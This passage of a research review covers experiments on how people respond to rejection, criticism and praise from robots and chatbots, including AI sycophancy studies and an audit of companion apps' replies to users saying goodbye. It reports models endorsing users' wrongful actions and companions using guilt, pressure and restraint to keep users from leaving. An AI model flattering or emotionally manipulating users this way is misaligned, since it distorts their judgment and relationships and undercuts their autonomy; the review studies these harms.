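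Arlinghaus and colleagues asked students what had influenced the robot. Twenty-two named their position in the line, which was broadly right, and seven named the content of their answers. Like the woman who thought she had done something to offend a lamp, these seven blamed themselves for a quirk in a gaze-tracking program.

Smaller cues than a missed turn can make people feel excluded. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023), in *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, compared robots that passed information to each other silently, in ordinary language, or in beeps. People felt more excluded by the beeping robots and trusted them less, presumably because they could tell the robots were talking but couldn't follow what was said. ITI/LARSyS's *Robotic ostracism and children* reports that children who watched two robots exclude another child felt less belonging and control than children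 who watched the robots include one.

### Criticism from a machine

Criticism, unlike rejection, gives the person something to dispute. *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction* (You, Nie and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which a robot taught 63 people a physical movement and then judged how well they copied it. A hidden experimenter controlled what the robot said. People were drawn to the robot when its feedback was good or neutral, and reacted strongly against it when the feedback was bad. Those who received bad feedback tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who received good feedback took the credit themselves.

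Psychologists call this self-serving bias, and it may protect people. A trainee who is told "You copied that movement badly" can reject the criticism by blaming a poor teacher or faulty sensors. It is harder to argue with a robot that says it doesn't want to see you again. This may be why the Connect 4 players' self-esteem fell, although the comparison is loose because You and colleagues measured reactions to the robot, while Nash and colleagues measured self-esteem.

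Criticism from a robot may do harm even when people dismiss it. At Carnegie Mellon University, Aaron Roth and colleagues had 40 people play a strategy game 35 times against Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper encouraged some players and disparaged others, with remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". According to Innovations Report's *Trash talk hurts, even when it comes from a robot*, both groups played more rationally with practice, but the disparaged players scored worse than the encouraged ones, regardless of their technical sophistication. One participant disliked the remarks but said he could not blame the robot, because someone had programmed it that way.

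The report doesn't describe a group that played against a neutral robot, so the gap could come from criticism making people play worse, encouragement making them play better, or both. It also doesn't describe a human opponent making the same remarks. *The Critical Robot* (Marx, Könczöl and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback from a robot with feedback from a human, and measured self-esteem, motivation and bodily responses, because researchers still knew little about how a humanlike robot's feedback affects people.

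Criticism from a companion could affect people more or less than criticism from Pepper. Pepper was an opponent, and people expect opponents to say unkind things. A companion that has praised its user's judgment for months is more credible when it disagrees, and it usually comments on the user's character or relationships rather than their moves in a game.

### Failures that feel like rejection

A machine can make people feel rejected without expressing any opinion about them. *The Effect of Anthropomorphized Technology Failure on the Desire to Connect* reports three experiments in which a product either worked or broke down, and either had humanlike features or did not. The humanlike features were slight. For example, a shopping assistant called Cobu had eyes and wrote in the first person, while the plain version had no eyes and used the third person.

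The second experiment is the most informative, because it measured feelings of rejection directly. It had 220 students play a memory game called Brainy, which then either gave them their score or showed an error message. The students rated how rejected, distressed, upset and angry they felt, and the researchers averaged the four answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Game worked | Game failed |
|---|---|---|
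| Humanlike version | 2.26 | 2.96 |
| Plain version | 2.46 | 2.48 |

The failure had almost no effect on how players of the plain version felt, but players of the humanlike version felt 0.70 points worse (an effect size, *d*, of just over 0.5). Frustration rose after a failure in both versions, so it alone does not explain the difference.

It is less clear whether the difference should be called "rejection", since three of the four items could also describe someone annoyed at losing a score. Even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. The statistical evidence is also weak, as the key test for feelings of rejection gave a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and other tests in the series gave values slightly above or below the cut-off.

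After the humanlike version failed, participants were more interested in a service for making friends. In the third experiment, with 407 people recruited online, they also had a stronger preference for eating their next meal with friends. These responses are more telling because they resemble what people want after other people reject them. If the same holds for AI companions, an outage or a loss of the companion's memory could push a user back towards other people, though this is less reassuring for someone who would normally turn to the companion as a friend.

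### Is it worse coming from a person?

In simple ball games, exclusion by a computer and exclusion by a human hurt about equally at first. Results from experiments with physical robots are less consistent. *Who Ignores You Matters* provides the clearest evidence that the source of the rejection matters. Its preregistered experiment had 117 participants in a manufacturing setting, with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot as a coworker. Being ignored threatened participants' sense of belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence, and it hurt most from a human and least from an industrial robot.

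The participants' explanations suggest a reason. When a human ignored them, they tended to think that the person disliked them. When a robot did, they put it down to a mechanical fault or its programming. They also judged the human less likeable and less intelligent than a robot that had done the same thing. Ignored participants were less motivated to make themselves pleasant, even though they still thought that this would work best on a human. This goes against Williams's account, in which many people cope by trying harder to please.

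An experiment with the humanoid robot iCub suggests the opposite. Cocchella and colleagues had iCub and a human confederate exclude 62 people from a game, after which one of the two partly let the participant back in. People whom the robot kept excluding reported more threat to their needs than people whom the human kept excluding. But whenever one kept excluding the participant, the other relented, so the result could mean either that continued exclusion by a robot hurts more than continued exclusion by a person, or that being let back in by a robot is more consoling. Participants who had never met iCub favoured it in both conditions, which suggests that novelty played some part.

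The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues helps to explain why results differ so much. It compared human and machine partners on 23 kinds of response, of which seven differed reliably. All seven were weaker with a machine:

| Response to the partner | How much weaker with a machine (in units similar to *d*) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act on purpose | 0.71 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.65 |
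| Holding the partner responsible for what happens | 0.51 |
| Rating the partner as competent | 0.46 |
| Acting morally or feeling guilt | 0.38 |
| Rating the partner as likeable | 0.35 |
| Feeling that someone is really there | 0.28 |

The other 16 measures showed no significant difference. They include trust, task performance and most aspects of how people experienced the interaction, such as satisfaction and arousal. They also include people's sense of control over events, the measure closest to one of the four basic needs. The Bayesian analysis strongly supported no difference in sense of control.

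Exclusion is not on the list, probably because of how Zhou and colleagues chose their studies. They covered only interactions between two parties, whereas Cyberball and most experiments based on it need three. They also pooled a response only if at least five studies had measured it, and few researchers have compared one-to-one rejection by a human and by a machine. Still, two of the largest differences in the table, in purpose and responsibility, concern the beliefs that make a rejection personal.

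Those differences depend heavily on the setting. In face-to-face interactions, people saw machines as far less able to act on purpose than humans, with a difference of 1.25. In interactions through a computer, the difference was 0.37 and not significant. People liked machines less than human partners only when the two looked different. People who merely imagined an interaction held machines much less responsible than humans, but the difference was small and not significant in the few studies with a real interaction.

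This could reconcile most of the conflicting results. In Cyberball, the "human" and the "computer" are the same figure on the same screen, so little reminds players which one they are dealing with. An industrial arm on a factory floor constantly reminds people that it is a machine, and people know that such machines malfunction. A companion is closer to Cyberball, because its messages appear on the same phone as a friend's and look much like them. The ball-game experiments are therefore probably the better guide to the first few minutes after a companion rejects someone, and knowing that it is a machine probably won't help much during that time.

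Later reactions to rejection by humans and machines may differ. *Why Always Me?* (2025), a study of job applicants by Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier that Universität Bielefeld summarises, found that rejection by a human and rejection by an algorithm felt comparable in the moment, but rejection by a human led to more brooding and self-blame. The threshold model predicts this sequence, which also agrees with the explanations people gave for the robot coworkers. It is harder to reconcile with Jauch and colleagues' much larger studies of computer games, in which later reactions did not differ either. This may be because people brood more over a hiring decision than over a ball game.

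Any such protection may be weaker with a companion than with a screening program, because a companion seems more human. *Who Ignores You Matters* found that seeing a coworker as more humanlike made being included more satisfying and being ignored more threatening.

### When a chatbot does the rejecting

The most direct test would have a language-model chatbot reject, ignore or criticise people, while a control group talked to the same chatbot behaving normally. This would be easy to run, since changing a chatbot's behaviour can take only a few lines of instructions. Yet few such experiments exist, and the available evidence comes mainly from chatbots refusing to answer questions.

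The experiment by Apostolou and colleagues is one of the few in which language-model characters deliberately exclude someone. Its six participants each wore an augmented-reality headset that showed two characters running on ChatGPT, using the now very old GPT-3.5. One character answered questions about unusual animals, such as the goblin shark, which the participant and a second character took turns asking. The first character was attentive for three rounds. From the fourth round, it stopped making eye contact, and when the participant asked something, it turned towards her for five seconds and then answered the second character instead.

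Participants' median score for positive feelings fell from 36 to 29 on a scale from 10 to 50, and their median score for negative feelings also fell, from 22 to 17. Neither change was statistically significant, but with six participants only a very large change could have been. There was no comparison group, so fifteen boring minutes with a headset might have had the same effect. The interviews are more useful. Most participants thought the system had a technical fault, and they lost interest. Current models are much more fluent, so users might now be less likely to mistake a silence for a fault, although they are used to apps freezing.

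In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the condition, the system never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Some refusals came with a reason, such as conflicting information.

People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. Refusing some questions did not lead people to consider the system's other answers more accurate. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty had the most negative view of systems that refused.

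Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether anyone felt rejected, and a chatbot that answers a tax law question with "I'm unable to answer that question" isn't criticising the person who asked. The effect of repetition does carry over to companions. If giving a reason softens the third refusal in an evening but not the tenth, designers can't rely on good explanations to keep users from minding when a companion keeps declining the same kind of conversation.

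The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less appropriate than refusals that offered information or pointed them elsewhere. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of responding to a request and asked users how the model should have behaved. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, while whether the user had a harmless motive accounted for almost none.

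Refusals probably come closest to rejection when someone has just confided in the chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals during emotional support. Thirteen of the users had experienced one while seeking support such as therapy, relationship advice or companionship. Across both groups, people rated the short-term psychological effects of refusals as worse than the long-term ones. Professionals considered refusals somewhat more helpful than users did. Most of the ratings came from people who were not describing a refusal of their own, so they are closer to opinions about refusals than to measurements of their effects.

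The same researchers then interviewed 16 users and professionals, who described harm that began well before the refusal, with what users had come to expect from the chatbot, and continued well after it, in what users did next.

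## Experiments on praise and agreement from AI

Psychologists began testing how people react to praise from machines long before companion apps existed. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they were still in a better mood than the neutral group, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. Their reactions resembled those of people who got sincere praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer works much as flattery from a person does, though they based the comparison on earlier research and did not test a human flatterer.

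That computer could only compliment people on a task, but a language model can also take a user's side in a personal conflict, such as a quarrel with her sister. Most recent experiments study this second kind of approval.

### How often AI takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. The 11,587 prompts came from three sources: ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the forum posts that the researchers chose, the community had decided that the poster was. They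 then calculated:

endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that explicitly do not)

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper measures the gap on ordinary advice from a human rate of 39%, so the 49% seems to be in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of actions in that set, more than twice the human rate, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understates the difference with the phrase "49 percent more likely". The models also endorsed 51% of the posters the Reddit community unanimously or mostly condemned, and 47% of the harmful acts.

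The formula leaves out replies that took no clear side. For ordinary advice, the typical model took a side in only about 885 of 3,027 replies, so the 87% describes only a minority of replies.

In one of the forum posts, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

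Models newer than GPT-4o also tend to side with the user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on more than 8,000 personal queries. It validated the user in 78% of its replies when given no special instructions, and in 50% when told to put accuracy above agreement. They also gave it 1,591 quarrels twice, once from each side. In 25% of them, it told both parties that they were not in the wrong. That may sometimes be fair, but the share rose to 63% when they instructed the model to be strongly sycophantic.

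Whether an AI agrees too much depends on whom it is standing in for. In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the main findings but questions the human baseline. Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they are sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warns that a less agreeable AI may seem less empathetic.

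In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is perfect, since users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because many users expect AI to be neutral, and they got similar results when they used paid online workers instead. They leave open how the models would compare with people close to the user.

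This comparison matters most for companions, since friends also take each other's side. The audit does not show that a companion agrees with a user more than her best friend would. But a best friend may know the sister and will still be around if the advice turns out badly.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Two used vignettes (short written scenarios) in which participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. In all four, the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants did not know the community's verdict. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions in the scenario, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

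Vignettes make groups easy to compare because everyone considers the same quarrel, but participants have no personal stake in it. In the third experiment, participants therefore recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

| | Vignette, tone varied | Vignette, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
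|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling "in the right" | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who read responses from a sycophantic AI or chatted with one to people who got a critical AI. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 7. In the live chat, the sycophantic AI raised the average feeling of being in the right from roughly 4.2 to 5.2 and lowered willingness to repair the conflict by half a point. These changes are sizeable for one conversation but smaller than in the vignettes, probably because people know much more about their own quarrels and have already made up their minds about some of them. The live chat is a better guide than the vignettes to what happens when someone tells a companion about her day.

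In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of those who got a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an approving one. Participants also rated approving replies as 9% to 15% better, and in the experiments on tone and live chat, those who got approving replies were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same AI.

An important weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared approval with disapproval, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from agreement making them surer. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as mild approval.

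Two other results suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of these effects. Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a preregistered study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with versions of the same model that had been given different instructions. Participants became less confident in 14% of discussions with the version told to put accuracy first, compared with 4% with the default version. Making the model more or less sycophantic did not significantly change how often people revised their opinions, which they did in about 37% of discussions.

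These studies measured slightly different things, since blaming a sister less is not the same as feeling less in the right. But a cautious reading of the *Science* paper is that users who hear approval miss a correction that would have changed their minds, which would still leave the sister without an apology.

### Why a machinelike tone or an AI label does not help

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's friendliness adds to its influence by writing the same replies in a warm, informal style and in a neutral, machinelike one. The style made no significant difference to how much people felt in the right or how willing they were to make up. In the next experiment, they used only the neutral replies and told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who were told a person had written the replies trusted the writer more and thought the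 advice was better, but the replies influenced the other group's judgment of the quarrel just as much.

The experiments had about 200 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest difference, but not one large enough to cancel an effect of one and a half or two points.

The most likely reason is that the user is influenced by what the reply says about the quarrel, which neither the tone nor the label changes. A sycophantic reply gives the user more arguments for her own side, and she can use them just as well if a machine produced them. Cheng and colleagues also found that such replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

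An AI label makes people trust a source less in general, but it may also make the source seem impartial, because people tend to think of machines that way. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its agreement. This is only a correlation, and people may call a verdict objective because they like it.

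Knowing that the source is a machine therefore seems to do little to protect people from the effects of its agreement. The evidence on rejection was more mixed, with some studies finding that people recovered better from a snub by a machine than from one by a person. Self-serving bias could explain the difference, because users have a motive to dismiss a snub as a program error but no motive to dismiss a compliment that way.

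Tone affects whether people trust the AI. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. People trusted the chatbot more when it moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone, but trusted it less and found it less authentic when it also complimented them. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in that agreement increased people's belief in the AI's integrity less when its style was warm.

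*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures separately how fawning people find a chatbot and how uncritically they think it agrees with them. In two studies, people who found a chatbot more fawning trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but trust was almost unrelated to perceived uncritical agreement. Users seem to discount gushing compliments but accept plain agreement. A companion that calmly replies "you were right to leave" may therefore have more influence than one that calls its user brilliant. However, users probably expect warmth from a companion and may find it less suspicious there than from a chatbot discussing cars.

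### Three weeks of agreement

The best evidence on repeated approval comes from five preregistered studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 3,075 participants in total. Because ordinary models tend to agree with users even without being instructed to, the researchers created a neutral chatbot for comparison by having a second model remove validating phrases from its replies.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. When 391 other people discussed a problem with one of two chatbots, those who got the sycophantic one reported more of both understanding (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), but no more useful information.

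In a third study, with 592 people, participants who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that it would take slightly more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

In the three-week trial, 1,364 American adults were in one of four groups, which researchers filled at random. One group had no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging AI. The topics were situations in which the user was considering or had done something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group differed as follows:

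| Outcome | Difference from the neutral group |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower by 0.19 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant change (*d* = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant change (*d* = −0.08) |
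| Willingness to admit that one might be wrong | No significant change (*d* = 0.01) |

These effects are small. The finding on social satisfaction is also less certain than the one on advice, because the researchers preregistered it as exploratory.

Satisfaction seems to have dropped because friends no longer stood out next to the AI, rather than because they had become less understanding. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The trial did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so this mediation analysis cannot establish that the narrower gap caused the drop.

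The results could underestimate the effect of a companion app. The chatbot in the trial kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas companion apps do, and many users talk to a companion far more than 12 times in three weeks. Even without that memory, participants felt more understood as the sessions went on. However, the effect on advice appeared early and then persisted, which is consistent with most of it arising quickly and then leveling off. This effect was also not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so the trial gives no sign that lonely people are most affected.

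In the last study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. The preference was clear but not overwhelming, since 45% chose a chatbot that stayed neutral or argued with them.

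Making an AI more flattering may not make users like it more. In the study by Naveed and Fain, people rated the accuracy-first version less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5) and less satisfying than the default (3.76 against 4.41). But the deliberately sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. Current models may already agree so readily that people notice a drop in agreement but not an increase. The accuracy-first version also differed in manner, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

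### Encouragement and disapproval from robots

These studies all relied mainly on what people said they felt or intended, but *Robots to the rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour. The 172 students played a computer game where every click inflated a balloon and added a penny to a temporary pot. They could bank the pot at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst. Some students played alone, and others played beside Pepper, the same type of robot that disparaged players at Carnegie Mellon. The robot either urged them on ("Why did you stop pumping?") or warned them ("I think you are risking too much").

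The students whom the robot discouraged pumped about 37% less than those who played alone. The students whom it encouraged did not pump significantly more. Following the warnings was a mistake, at least financially. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 127, so a player who always stopped after *n* pumps could expect to win:

average winnings per balloon = *n* × (127 − *n*) / 127 pence

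Expected winnings are highest at about 64 pumps. The discouraged students won about 36% less than those who played alone, so they must have stopped well before that point.

The warnings had a stronger effect on students who had a better impression of the robot, which may be relevant to companions because users usually like them. But Gummerum and colleagues asked about the robot after the game, and students who had taken its advice may have rated it more highly to justify their choice.

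The lack of an effect from encouragement is harder to interpret. The students who played alone described themselves as more willing to take risks than the other two groups did, which could have hidden a real increase in the encouraged group. Gummerum and colleagues attribute this difference to chance in the random assignment. But the students rated themselves after the game, so half an hour of comments about risk may have changed how they saw themselves. Gummerum and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which a robot's encouragement increased risk-taking and one, with on-screen characters, in which only discouragement had an effect.

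On balance, disapproval from a machine seems to change people more reliably than approval does. People's self-esteem fell when a robot rejected them after a game of Connect 4, but it did not rise when the robot said it wanted to see them again.

A robot's approval can also affect the relationship between two people. *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Ting-Han Lin and colleagues in which pairs of strangers answered eight personal questions, such as what matters most in a life well lived. A robot agreed or disagreed with each person's answer, and the pair then settled on a joint answer.

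In the first experiment, 172 people met NAO, a humanlike robot that could speak. Its disagreement grew stronger over the session, ending with lines such as "I am fundamentally opposed with your viewpoint". Pairs felt closer to each other when the robot agreed with them and more distant when it disagreed. Whether it treated both people alike mattered less. In the second, 150 people met a lamp-like robot that could only nod or shake its head. Here, closeness depended on whether the robot treated both people the same. Pairs felt closer when it did, and closest when it disagreed with both, perhaps because this gave them a common enemy.

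One experiment tested museum visitors in the United States and the other tested students in Israel, so the type of robot may not be the only reason the results differed. In interviews, though, people who met the lamp often said that they did not take its opinions seriously. An AI companion is much more like NAO than the lamp, because it talks and responds to what each person has said. If a couple consulted one together, its criticism could sour their conversation even if it was fair to both of them. More often, one partner consults it alone and is told that she is right, and no experiment on pairs has tested this situation.

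### Three explanations of why approval works

A user may want the AI to think well of her, and so try to earn its approval. She may take its agreement as evidence that she is right. Or she may enjoy feeling understood, whatever she thinks of the AI's judgment. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Wanting the AI's approval | People adjust what they do to please the AI, especially if they like it |
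| Taking agreement as evidence | People become surer of their views, especially if they think the AI is objective, and ignore praise that they know is unearned |
| Enjoying being understood | People feel better and come back, without necessarily becoming surer of anything |

The results on quarrels best fit the explanation that people treat an AI's approval as evidence, as they would a second opinion. People who read an approving reply became more convinced that they were right. The effect was stronger in those who saw the adviser as objective, and a friendly tone did not strengthen it. If so, they are relying on weak evidence, since the models endorsed half of the people whom the Reddit community had blamed.

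But the value of praise as evidence cannot explain why Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed compliments that they knew were unrelated to their work. This explanation also fits badly with the three-week trial, in which feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards the AI as a source of advice. Greater certainty did not account for the shift, and people in the sycophantic group felt no more certain of their views than those in the neutral group. The reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic AI were also about understanding and ease. The best explanation of why people return to an agreeable AI is therefore that they enjoy feeling understood, even if that is not what changes their minds about a quarrel.

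Some users seek out this feeling knowingly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating and had found ways to detect it, such as proposing a bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, but their accounts show that someone can recognise approval as sycophantic and still want it.

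The evidence is weakest for the idea that people want the AI's approval for its own sake. The strongest evidence for it comes from the balloon game, in which students changed their behaviour after a robot criticised it, particularly if they liked the robot. But the students did not know the odds, so they may simply have taken "I think you are risking too much" as useful information. In the experiments with pairs, the robots' opinions did not noticeably change the joint answers, which would be surprising if people were trying to please the robots.

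This explanation may have little support mainly because nobody has tested it properly. A direct test would use approval that carries no information about which option is better. For example, researchers could tell participants that a coin toss will decide which of two equally good options a companion praises, then see whether they pick the praised option anyway. The best participants would be people who have used the companion for months, since people have little reason to crave approval from a chatbot they have just met.

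*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper about delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots, argues that feeling understood can itself lead people to accept what a chatbot tells them, regardless of the content. The three-week trial found no such effect in ordinary users, whose certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. But few people develop delusions, so a trial of this size could easily include none of them.

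### Should a companion's approval count for more than an assistant's?

Approval from a long-term AI companion probably counts for more than identical approval from an assistant, since people like their companions and feel understood by them, but no experiment has compared the two. Whether it should count for more depends on what the user wants from it.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by three members of the team that ran the three-week trial, compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The researchers asked both versions the same questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user, to separate giving in to the user from ordinary errors. The warmer versions gave in more often. Companions are warm by design and usually hear only one side of a quarrel, so their agreement should count for less as evidence that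 the user is right.

How much an endorsement is worth depends on how often the adviser would have given it anyway. Suppose a user has no idea whether she was right, so that the chance is 50%. After an endorsement, the chance becomes:

chance that she is right = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Here *R* is how often the adviser endorses people who are right, and *W* is how often it endorses people who are wrong. The table works this out for three advisers. The 51% was measured on Reddit posts in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

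| Adviser | Endorses people who are right (*R*) | Endorses people who are wrong (*W*) | Chance she is right after an endorsement | Chance she is right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Typical model | 95% | 51% | 65% | 9% |
| Very agreeable companion | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |

Approval from the very agreeable companion is very weak evidence, because it raises the chance only from 50% to 52%. Its criticism is still strong evidence because it is rare. Users therefore have a sensible reason to react more strongly to disapproval than to approval, as many participants in these experiments did. This reason applies only if the companion criticises people because of what they did, and not because of an update or a quirk of phrasing.

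A user who has told an AI companion about a quarrel with her sister can test its agreement by describing the quarrel again in a new chat, this time as her sister. If the companion sides with the sister too, its agreement with the user was very little evidence that she was right.

A companion's approval can comfort a user even when it is inaccurate. Someone who has had an awful day may only want to hear that her feelings make sense, and a friend would probably tell her so without first checking the facts. But if she is upset with her sister, she also comes away with a judgment of her sister that may be wrong, and she may act on it.

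## How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

The approval in those experiments came in response to something the user had done or described, whereas a manipulative farewell comes when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is the main study of such farewells in commercial apps. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp first released it in August 2025 and have since revised it.

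Users can close a companion app without saying goodbye, and they usually do. In real conversations from three companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones than in short ones. The people who say goodbye therefore probably include many of the most absorbed users. A goodbye also gives the app a chance to reply before the user leaves.

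### What six apps replied

For their audit, De Freitas and colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with a language model writing the user's side. After four exchanges they sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers then looked for six tactics in the replies:

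| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: implying that leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: demanding an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: hinting at something worth staying for | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
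| Restraint: acting as if the user needs permission to go | The character grabs her arm and tells her she isn't going | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with its story | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The apps differed widely in how often they used any of them:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
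| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

In the study, five apps gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes, or 37.4%. This headline figure excludes Flourish, an app for mental health and wellbeing. Including it would lower the rate to 31%. The abstract of the first version gave 43%, which the researchers later corrected to 37%. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the corrected figure was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

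The two coders agreed on almost every reply, so they were clearly applying the same rule. But they had also co-written the study, and their rule was broad. The most common tactic, premature exit, appeared in 128 replies and includes questions like "You're leaving already?", which a host usually asks just to be polite. Even if all 128 were harmless, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies, or about 25%, used one of the other tactics. Emotional neglect and restraint, the hardest to mistake for good manners, appeared in at most 13%.

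The ranking of the apps is less certain than the overall result. With 200 replies per app, chance alone could move a rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. PolyBuzz and Talkie are therefore effectively tied, but the gap between them and Chai is far too large to be chance. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI but created a new companion each time on Replika, so some of the differences may reflect which characters are popular on an app.

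### Goodbyes on other apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication, though Replika is the only one of its five apps that was in the first audit. In November 2025, the researchers told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky and Replika expressed concern and asked for a reason. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

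Rauh and colleagues sent only one such message to each app, so they could not estimate how often each app behaves this way. But they found the behaviour in apps outside the first audit, and Replika's companion was still questioning users' departures three months after De Freitas and colleagues published their findings.

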